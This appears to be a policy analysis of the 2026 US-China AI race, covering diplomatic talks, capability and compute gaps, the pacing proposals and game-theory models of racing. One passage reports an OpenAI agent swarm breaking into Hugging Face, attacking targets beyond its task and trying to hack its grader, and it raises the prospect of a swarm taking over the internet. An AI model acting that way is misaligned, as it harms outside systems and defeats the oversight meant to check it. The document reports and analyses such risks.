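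Two days later, the newspaper argued that American officials who opposed a slowdown and executives who wanted one were both trying to contain China. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," an accusation many Americans also make against China.

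Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was milder, saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would make it harder to govern AI well. His statement carries more weight than an analyst's opinion in *Global Times*, though it doesn't commit China to anything.

Some Chinese writers do describe a race. In an essay published on 23 September 2026, Zhou says that every major country sees AI as a way to seize the high ground of future development, and that governments and companies are competing fiercely. Zhou also writes of an escalating "model contest" and takes pride in how quickly Chinese companies are catching up. The contest Zhou describes is largely about cheap, capable models and the electricity to run them, which is closer to David Sacks's idea of winning than to Aschenbrenner's.

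On 16 November 2026 the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a much more alarming essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing, 2026). Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

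The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay on global governance, and Qing does not go on to call for slower development. Qing wants countries to set safety limits that nobody may cross while leaving room for innovation, and suggests building trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Qing also attacks "individual countries", plainly meaning the US, for repeated export controls and for forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations.

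China would benefit from much of what the essay recommends. It wants the US to lift the controls. It would also have more influence in the UN, or in the World AI Cooperation Organization it set up in Shanghai in 2026, than in groups led by Washington. A proposal to cooperate on disaster relief would not burden Chinese AI companies. The essay suggests that the party takes the danger seriously enough to print such a piece, but it is weaker evidence that China would accept limits on its own laboratories.

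Worry about losing control of AI was not new in China. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collected public statements from both countries. In one, a Peking University paper said that the default result of an intelligence explosion would "inevitably be catastrophic". In another, a 2024 Chinese technical standard told companies to be cautious with AI that had the "ability to deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". The collection was limited to statements about extreme risks, so it can't show how common such views were, but it shows that they had reached the people who write China's standards.

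By September 2026, Chinese policymakers were preparing for some of the risks that worried American researchers, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). This weakens the claim that the US would be alone in worrying about safety. But China has so far promised both safety and economic growth in its plans, so it's unclear what it would do if the two conflicted.

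The *Qiushi* essay also complicates the sceptics' case. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke could say that China's advisers did not expect AGI soon, but a party journal that discusses an intelligence explosion is at least taking the possibility seriously. A government that believes one is possible might rush to start it first or might try to stop anyone from starting it. The essay favours control and cooperation, though a single essay does not establish government policy.

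### The talks of 2026

The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, without producing a joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the agreement in their written accounts of the meeting.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president in nine years (Fudan University, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*, 2026). Four days after the visit, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to talks on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries' trade negotiators discussed AI in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington (China Daily,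 *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

The Washington summit of 23 to 25 September produced the clearest commitments. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House also announced both. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

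The two written accounts use different names for the technology. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Trump's officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean that the two countries have agreed to discuss AI far more capable than people.

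A channel for communicating about AI incidents could be useful even if the US and China agree on nothing else. Xiao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, explains in *Beyond the AI Race* that a malfunctioning AI system may be hard to tell apart from a deliberate attack. Suppose an AI agent run by an American company breaks into a Chinese power station's computers by mistake. Chinese officials might conclude that the US was preparing for war, and they would have little time to check. With a working channel, American officials could quickly tell them what had happened and help stop the agent. The Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe them, which is why Xiao also wants experts from both countries to hold joint exercises and compare their safety tests.

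Neither government has published details of how the channel will work. The channel would be most useful if they had agreed in advance on what counts as an incident, who must report it and how fast. Otherwise each government could decide for itself whether to report an embarrassing accident.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. China's written account of the meeting is *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), a Xinhua report republished by China's internet regulator. In it, Xi says that the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". His statement was not part of a joint text. The account separately reports that Trump wanted more cooperation on farming, energy and superintelligence. It does not mention military AI.

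The American side reported more. The next day Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", but did not say what they would be. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

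Bessent described the military agreement in two ways that would have very different effects. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", which could cover each target that a drone attacks. He then said that no "major military operation" should start without a human, which would allow a commander to approve an operation once and leave every later decision to machines. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

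The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covered less than the agreement Bessent described, but it was firmer because both governments put it in writing. China may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since it fits what Xi said about human control. But China's government has not confirmed it, so the claim rests on an American official's account of a private conversation.

None of these commitments would slow the development of AGI in either country. Bessent said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI on the day he met Xi (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The same week, his Commerce Department tightened the rules on chips that Chinese companies use abroad.

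The talks show that China's government is willing to discuss AI risks with the US while the two countries compete, and to put a few modest commitments in writing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

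## How large the American lead is, and whether it allows a slowdown

How cautious the United States can be depends partly on how far ahead it is. In 2026 its best released models were probably four to nine months ahead of China's. Its lead in computing power was much larger, at about nine to one. Neither country is clearly ahead in using AI.

### Months behind in capability

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score. By this measure, American companies have built every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

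Epoch AI also compares the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, with the best closed ones. Since January 2026 the open models have been four months behind on average, or 8 points on Epoch's scale, which is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take seven months to gain. A fall from seven months to four therefore need not mean that China has got closer, because the same difference in ability amounts to fewer months if American models are improving faster than before.

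In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reported that, in its own tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI used a method borrowed from school exams, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. By these estimates, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

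DeepSeek's own tests made V4 Pro look as good as American models only two months old. The choice of tests explains most of the difference between this result and CAISI's. On one set of competition maths problems, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, sometimes by accident when the questions appear in the training data. CAISI has an obvious national interest in the result, but it committed to its tests before seeing how the models did. According to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek also admitted in its technical paper that it was three to six months behind.

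A lead expressed as a percentage is easier to misread than one expressed in months. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 9 percent in January 2024 and 2 percent in February 2025. Those figures came from a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, which measures people's preferences more than a model's ability to do a week's work. The 2026 edition put the gap at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026).

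Bloomberg Intelligence, using other tests, found a gap of 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, down from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year (ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October a Chinese state newspaper reported a gap of about 3 percent, the lowest on record (China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). A gap that small may not mean the models are nearly equal, because every good model scores near the top on an easy test.

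Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). It did worse in hacking tests run by the British and American governments, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models used about 20 of the flaws to run code of their own choosing, and Kimi K3 did so with none.

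Reports in late 2026 differed on whether the gap was closing. In September, an Associated Press story reported that China was catching up (ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026). By the end of November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. CFR had suggested in the spring that the gap might widen as American companies used AI to build their next models. None of these comparisons can include unreleased models, so the true lead could be longer or shorter than the tests suggest.

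### Compute

The nine-to-one figure comes from *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought. It fits with other estimates. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the US in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and the largest American technology companies were due to spend about $670 billion on clusters in 2026. Carnegie calls the lead fragile, partly because American companies struggle to get permits and grid connections.

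China's chipmakers are much further behind than its AI developers. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Those figures leave out the American chips that Chinese companies buy, rent abroad or smuggle. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That is less than half a percent of what the American companies planned to spend in a year.

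The United States has nine times as much compute as China but leads by only a few months, partly because more American companies share that compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one. By Scott Alexander's rule of thumb, ten times the compute gives a lead of one to two years, so 3.5 times would give roughly 7 to 13 months. The measured lead is at the bottom of that range or below it, so copying may also have narrowed it.

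### Deployment

Chinese models are doing better in the market than their test scores suggest. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that businesses across the American economy already used Chinese open-weight models, often in ways that were hard to track. These models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best, and the committee found no American open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

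The committee compares this with Huawei's phone network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which later cost taxpayers billions to remove. The comparison is only partly right, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Beijing does, and replacing software is usually easier than replacing phone masts. But a model could contain weaknesses that ordinary tests miss, and these are hard to remove if nobody knows where they are.

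American companies still earn more from AI than Chinese companies do, and they have far more chips to run it on. The Stanford index counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the US in a year, while China led in robots. The US can therefore deploy more AI, but many people who can run AI themselves choose China's cheap models. Pausing research on stronger models would not directly change either advantage.

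### How a follower closes the gap

Distillation is the cheapest way to catch up. A developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions, such as coding problems, and records its answers and any reasoning it shows. The developer then trains its own model to answer in the same way. The developer must start with a fairly capable model, but it avoids much of the trial and error that went into the stronger model.

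On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, Reuters reported. Developers everywhere do use it, and it isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In September 2025, according to Chhabra, Anthropic also barred any company with majority Chinese ownership, wherever it was based, though such a company can still use someone else's account.

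The importance of distillation is harder to judge. One American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The House committee agreed with the official, and added that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. V4 Pro's weaker results on private tests are what one would expect if the model had copied answers without gaining all the underlying skill, but also if its developer had prepared it for the public tests.

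Theft would be faster, because a spy who copied a model's weights would get the whole model at once. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as such theft is possible, and cites a 2024 RAND study which found that the leading laboratories were not on course to keep out a determined government. A thief would still need chips to run the model and people who could improve it. Published research also spreads methods within weeks, though American laboratories read Chinese papers too.

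*America First*, an essay on whether American companies could slow down without China, suggests measuring how much of each foreign model comes from American ones. If the share is large, an American slowdown would slow China too, and coordination among American laboratories might be enough to keep their lead. The essay calls this speculation. If it is right, the committee's evidence of Chinese copying is also evidence that the US can slow down without losing its lead.

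But a follower can catch up by copying, even if it can't get ahead that way. Suppose China is seven months behind and both countries are moving at the same speed. If American laboratories drop to half speed and Chinese ones do not, China catches up in 14 months. If the American laboratories drop to three-quarters speed, it takes 28 months. Chinese laboratories would then have to make their own discoveries and might slow down too, but the American lead would already be gone.

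### From the pause letter to pacing

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 called for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and for governments to impose a moratorium if laboratories refused. Elon Musk signed it, but no leading laboratory paused.

Eric Schmidt objected that a pause would benefit China, and Prasad and Welch made the same objection in more detail. A six-month pause that China ignored would have used up most of the American lead, which averaged seven months. This was a good objection to a pause by the US alone, but a weaker one to the letter, which asked every laboratory to stop. The letter did not, however, offer a way to make Chinese laboratories comply.

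In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), Dario Amodei gives a different reason for having rejected a pause in 2023. He argues that nobody could have used the time well, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack. He compares studying their dangers then to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

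Two developments changed Amodei's mind about speed. First, AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, and progress had become drastically faster since the summer. Then a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

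His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's, and check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance. They would need their governments' help, because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems.
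3. The US and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify them.

Under pacing in this sense, companies would keep training models but take long enough over each one to make it safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. According to IFP, a think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked for something similar in July, when they called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

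*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and because he thinks careful companies can build AI safely. He wants talks with China, but would keep the export controls.

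The extra year or two Amodei wants is longer than the American lead in models, so China could catch up if it carried on at full speed. His plan works only if export controls widen the lead, if slower American progress also slows China, or if China agrees to slow down. He is relying mainly on the controls, but they also make an agreement harder, as Beijing's hostile response to the September essay showed.

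In November, Anthropic's CEO called a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. By early December he seemed a little more open to one. He would support a pause if it were verifiable and China joined, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). If China's participation is now his main condition, he and people who want a pause disagree largely about whether anyone could get China to join and check that it had.

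### Responses to Amodei

Altman and Musk both backed Amodei's call within days. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers did too, while politicians were divided. Voicing support commits a company to little until its competitors have to slow down too, but OpenAI had already suffered setbacks from going too fast. Parrack notes that it had to halt training and cancel a release because of safety problems. Altman also said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

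Republican leaders were less receptive. Two days after the essay appeared, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Mike Johnson warned about a moratorium, which Amodei had not proposed. Scott Bessent later emphasized keeping the American lead, which is closer to a real disagreement with Amodei. Amodei also wants to stay ahead, but he thinks the US can use some of its lead without losing all of it.

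Other critics think Amodei concedes too much to the race. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if AI is as dangerous as he believes, rules cannot apply only to democracies. It calls for a United Nations process, drawing on arms control, to work out how to verify limits on frontier AI before the next big jump in ability. This would avoid asking China to obey rules its rivals wrote, but it would be slow, and Amodei is worried about the next 6 to 12 months.

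*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay written before the pacing proposals, disputes his reason for rejecting a halt by arguing that a government that represses its own people does not necessarily threaten others. It doesn't discuss Taiwan, which China claims and has not ruled out taking by force.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

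- They monitor what their models can do and how they behave, during training and afterwards, and make sure that models do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor checks them too.
- A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

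The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

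Amodei's description is more accurate. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, and the accord has no penalty for breaking it. Still, using outside auditors is close to the first step of his plan, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. They could use those meetings to discuss a limit on the pace of development if they later wanted one.

### Forethought's calculation

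Parrack assumes the safety case for pacing is sound and asks whether the American lead allows it. Pacing here means running AI research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that laboratories use for it, while continuing to sell AI to customers. Parrack argues that the lead does allow pacing, because the US is a few months ahead in research but years ahead in compute, which is its most important advantage.

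Parrack's calculation starts with a leading American laboratory that has 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. The extra compute lets it run more experiments at once, but research doesn't speed up in proportion, because researchers often need one result before they can design the next test. Parrack estimates that the American laboratory would work about 1.9 times as fast as the Chinese one if the two had equally good AI, which is roughly the square root of its compute advantage.

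The table shows what happens if the American laboratory shifts part of its research compute to other uses, assuming that both laboratories normally devote the same share of their compute to research.

| Share of its research compute the American laboratory keeps using | Compute compared with the Chinese laboratory | Research speed compared with the Chinese laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
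| 57% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 29% | the same | the same |

The American laboratory could therefore match its rival's pace with 29 percent of its research compute and use the other 71 percent for safety, security or customers. This share doesn't depend on the square root, since equal laboratories with equal compute should move equally fast, but the time gained does. At the rival's pace, research that would have taken the American laboratory 12 months would take about 22, and the extra ten months are nearly the extra year that Amodei wants. Parrack also suggests using twice as much compute as the Chinese laboratory, which would still extend the American lead by about four months every ten months.

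The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that during a temporary pause, the government could require companies to use all their compute for inference, which means running existing models instead of improving them. Customers would probably welcome the extra capacity, so a company could still earn money, and pacing would cost it less than shutting down its data centres. Parrack argues that the company might also lose little time overall if it avoided accidents like OpenAI's, which have caused delays of weeks or months. That assumes slower work would have prevented the accidents.

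The calculation does not fit the past record well. If American laboratories had been working 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, their lead should have grown by almost 11 months a year. Epoch instead finds that the lead has averaged seven months since 2023 and was recently about four. Copying by Chinese laboratories may have offset their slower pace, in which case an American laboratory that slowed to that pace would lose ground. Or more compute may give a laboratory a fixed head start instead of a faster pace, as Alexander's rule of thumb suggests. In that case, an American laboratory that used only as much compute as its rival would eventually lose its whole lead.

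Parrack responds to the worry about copying by arguing that laboratories could use the extra time to protect their secrets. Parrack also expects compute to matter more in future, because it will increasingly run the AI systems that do the research. Both points are plausible, but they make the 29 percent figure a lower limit on what the US would need, and using twice the rival's compute would be safer.

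### Pooled chips, failed controls and accidents

China has not pooled its companies' compute so far, but Parrack raises the objection that it could, while competition and antitrust law kept American companies from doing the same. If four Chinese laboratories of equal size combined, they would have 14 percent more compute than the leading American one. If the US also pooled all its compute, its advantage would return to nine to one, and by the square-root rule its research would be three times as fast as China's. The US could prepare by making it legal for its companies to cooperate in an emergency.

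Failed export controls would do more damage. The Institute for Progress thinks the American advantage in new compute could fall to two to one. If chip sales eventually cut the advantage in all compute to that level, and each company kept the same share of its country's compute, a leading American laboratory would have only about 0.8 times as much compute as its Chinese rival, and so none to give up. Someone who wants American laboratories to slow down therefore has a strong reason to support export controls, at least until China agrees to slow down too.

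The US could also lose its lead by accident. Tests of the same Chinese model have placed it anywhere from two to eight months behind American models, and a Chinese laboratory might keep its best model secret. American laboratories could therefore think they had time to spare when they had none. If they were three months behind, they could return to full speed and, working 1.9 times as fast as the Chinese laboratories, catch up in a little over three months. It might take longer, because they would have to take chips back from customers and restart large experiments.

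Parrack argues that the US would be in a strong position even if it lost its lead. With AI of equal quality and nine times the compute, it could run about nine times as many AI workers as China, including several defenders for every Chinese attacker. If China used half its compute for research and the US matched that amount, the US would have 17 times as much left for everything else (8.5 units to 0.5, counting China's total as 1). If three American laboratories each matched China's entire research effort separately, the US would still have 15 times as much left.

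Having nine times as many AI systems would help a lot in an economic contest or a long war. It would help less against a cyberattack that had to succeed only once, or against a rival a few months ahead that could improve its AI so quickly that the weaker systems couldn't compete, even with their greater numbers.

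## When racing is the best choice, and how belief in a race can cause one

A large enough lead would let the United States slow down, but whether it should slow down also depends on how China would respond. China might slow down too, or use the time to catch up. Chinese leaders have to make the same guess about the United States. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when racing makes sense and when it leaves both countries worse off.

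### A model with two countries

In a simple model, two equally matched countries are developing advanced AI. Each chooses to race or be cautious without knowing the other's choice. A country that races goes as fast as it can and skips safety work that would delay it. Each country values leading at 1, its rival leading at V, and a catastrophe at 0. V is close to 1 if coming second hardly matters and close to 0 if it is almost as bad as a catastrophe.

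A country that races alone ends up leading with probability 0.8. If both race or neither does, each has an even chance of leading. The probability of catastrophe is 0.05 if neither country races, m if one does and h if both do. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows the true values, but the model can show how the best choice depends on them.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain in *Against racing to AGI* why racing would raise the danger. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Testing also achieves less if nobody is willing to stop when it reveals a danger.

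The value of a choice is the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the average value of leading or trailing. For a country that races alone with V = 0.4 and m = 0.2, this is 0.8 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4), or 0.704. The table shows what each combination of choices is worth to one country.

| Assumptions | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
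| V = 0.4, m = 0.2, h = 0.3 | 0.665 | 0.704 | 0.416 | 0.490 | Race |
| V = 0.4, m = 0.3, h = 0.4 | 0.665 | 0.616 | 0.364 | 0.420 | Depends on the rival |
| V = 0.8, m = 0.3, h = 0.4 | 0.855 | 0.672 | 0.588 | 0.540 | Be cautious |

With V = 0.4 and the lower risks, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing gives 0.704 instead of 0.665 against a cautious rival, and 0.49 instead of 0.416 against a racing one. So both countries race and get 0.49 each, although they would have got 0.665 if both had been cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to be cautious would not solve it, because each country would gain by breaking its promise.

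If racing is more dangerous (m = 0.3 and h = 0.4), the best choice depends on what the rival does. Racing against a cautious rival leaves a country 0.049 worse off than being cautious would, and being cautious against a racing rival leaves it 0.056 worse off than racing would. Racing is therefore the better choice only if the rival is more than about 47 percent likely to race. This is called a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will settle for a hare if he expects the other to wander off.

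If V is 0.8 and the risks stay at these higher levels, caution is always better. Even against a rival that is certain to race, caution gives 0.588, compared with 0.54 for racing.

In a stag hunt, two countries can start racing just because each expects the other to race, even if neither the technology nor what either country wants has changed. In the other two cases, a country's best choice does not depend on its beliefs about its rival.

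Statements by AI executives fit this pattern, but they don't show whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at Davos in January 2026, in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so," and Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well. In both games, though, everyone would rather that all were cautious than that all raced. To tell them apart, we would need to know whether Google or Anthropic would keep its word if it could secretly carry on, and neither man was asked that.

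### What makes racing worthwhile

Disagreements about the race argument are often disagreements about V. With the higher risks in the table, racing is always better if V is below about 0.25, and caution is always better if V is above about 0.62. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe should therefore race despite a 40 percent chance of disaster, while someone who thinks it would be a moderate loss should not.

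According to a Lowy Institute article on why deterrence cannot stop an AGI arms race, countries will race even when catastrophe is likely, because they think "guaranteed defeat and the loss of sovereignty" would be worse. The model partly supports this. If V is 0, a country should race against a cautious rival unless racing alone carries a risk above about 41 percent. But defeat is guaranteed only if the leader gains lasting dominance, and James Fearon and others doubt that it would. A country that lost control of its own AI might also lose its sovereignty.

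The choice also depends on how much danger a second racer adds. In a Time article, *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), Katja Grace lists this among the ways AI differs from an ordinary arms race. She compares AI developers to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. One person decides to sprint, reasoning that Bob, another person in the crowd, might sprint anyway and would be less careful.

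If the risk of disaster is 30 percent whether one country races or both do, a country gains by joining a race its rival has already started. But with V = 0.4, if joining raises the risk from 30 percent to more than 48 percent, the country does better to stay cautious even when its rival races. People who cite China's recklessness as a reason to hurry therefore need to say how much danger American hurry would add. It might add a lot, because American companies build the most capable models and would usually be the first to reach a dangerous level.

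*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. Cities might compete to drag wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that an enemy will get a bigger one. Their hurry would not show that the horses contained treasure. In the same way, companies' rush to build AI is evidence that they think speed serves their interests, but not that it does. That belief still matters because in a stag hunt a country has to take account of its rival's mistakes.

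*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reaches similar conclusions with a slightly different model. Two countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. The model takes how much a country improves its odds of coming first by racing when the other does not, and multiplies this by the difference in value between coming first and coming second. With the values used above, the result is 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18. If the expected harm from the added danger is below this figure, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above, mutual caution is stable once both countries expect it.

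In the RAND model, racing is always the best reply to a racing rival, so caution cannot be the best choice in every circumstance. This follows from the assumption that one racer creates all the danger and a second adds none. The researchers acknowledge that changing this assumption would change the game. The assumption is a large one because it rules out the possibility that Grace's sprinter makes the ice more likely to break.

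Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that follow the same policy in every round until AGI arrives. Caution is then easier to sustain if it brings more benefit than racing in the meantime, and if AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round. Suppose the temptation to race outweighs the drawbacks of racing by 0.1. With a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, caution has to yield about 0.011 more per round than racing. With a 50 percent chance, it has to yield 0.1 more. By this reasoning, the rapid progress of 2026 made caution harder to sustain, though it also led more people to believe caution was needed.

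### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

*Against racing to AGI* uses four payoff tables to argue that the race is a stag hunt. In the first table, which represents the view the paper rejects, each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters, so they can't be compared with the probabilities above.

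They then lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the risks, several of which would remain even if engineers could make AI do what its owners wanted. For example, someone could use obedient AI to seize power, or a country that expected to lose might start a war. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive strategic advantage. Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would reduce the dangers and might ease tensions between the countries.

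The conclusion depends on the final change, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Before that change, a country gets 3 against a cautious rival whether or not it races. Against a racing rival, it gets 1 if it races and 0 if it doesn't, so racing is never worse and sometimes better. A country loses by racing against a cautious rival only after the change. A supporter of racing could accept all the arguments about danger and still reject this change by denying that the US and China could cooperate well enough to make restraint that valuable.

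Racing also remains the better reply to a racing rival in all four tables. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race whatever happens. They consider this unrealistic, since no country is bound to race and each can influence the other. They also leave open the possibility that human extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival, which would make caution a better choice than their tables suggest.

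### What rivals know about each other

An early model of an AI race suggests that everyone is less safe when rivals know more about each other. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster.

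Success is worth 1 to the winning team and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the team's "enmity" towards its rivals, so an enmity of 0.6 corresponds to V = 0.4 above. At the maximum enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The chance of disaster depends on what the teams know about their capabilities. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2, the paper's formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. The chance is about 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if each knows both. Halving the enmity lowers the last two figures to 19 and 23 percent.

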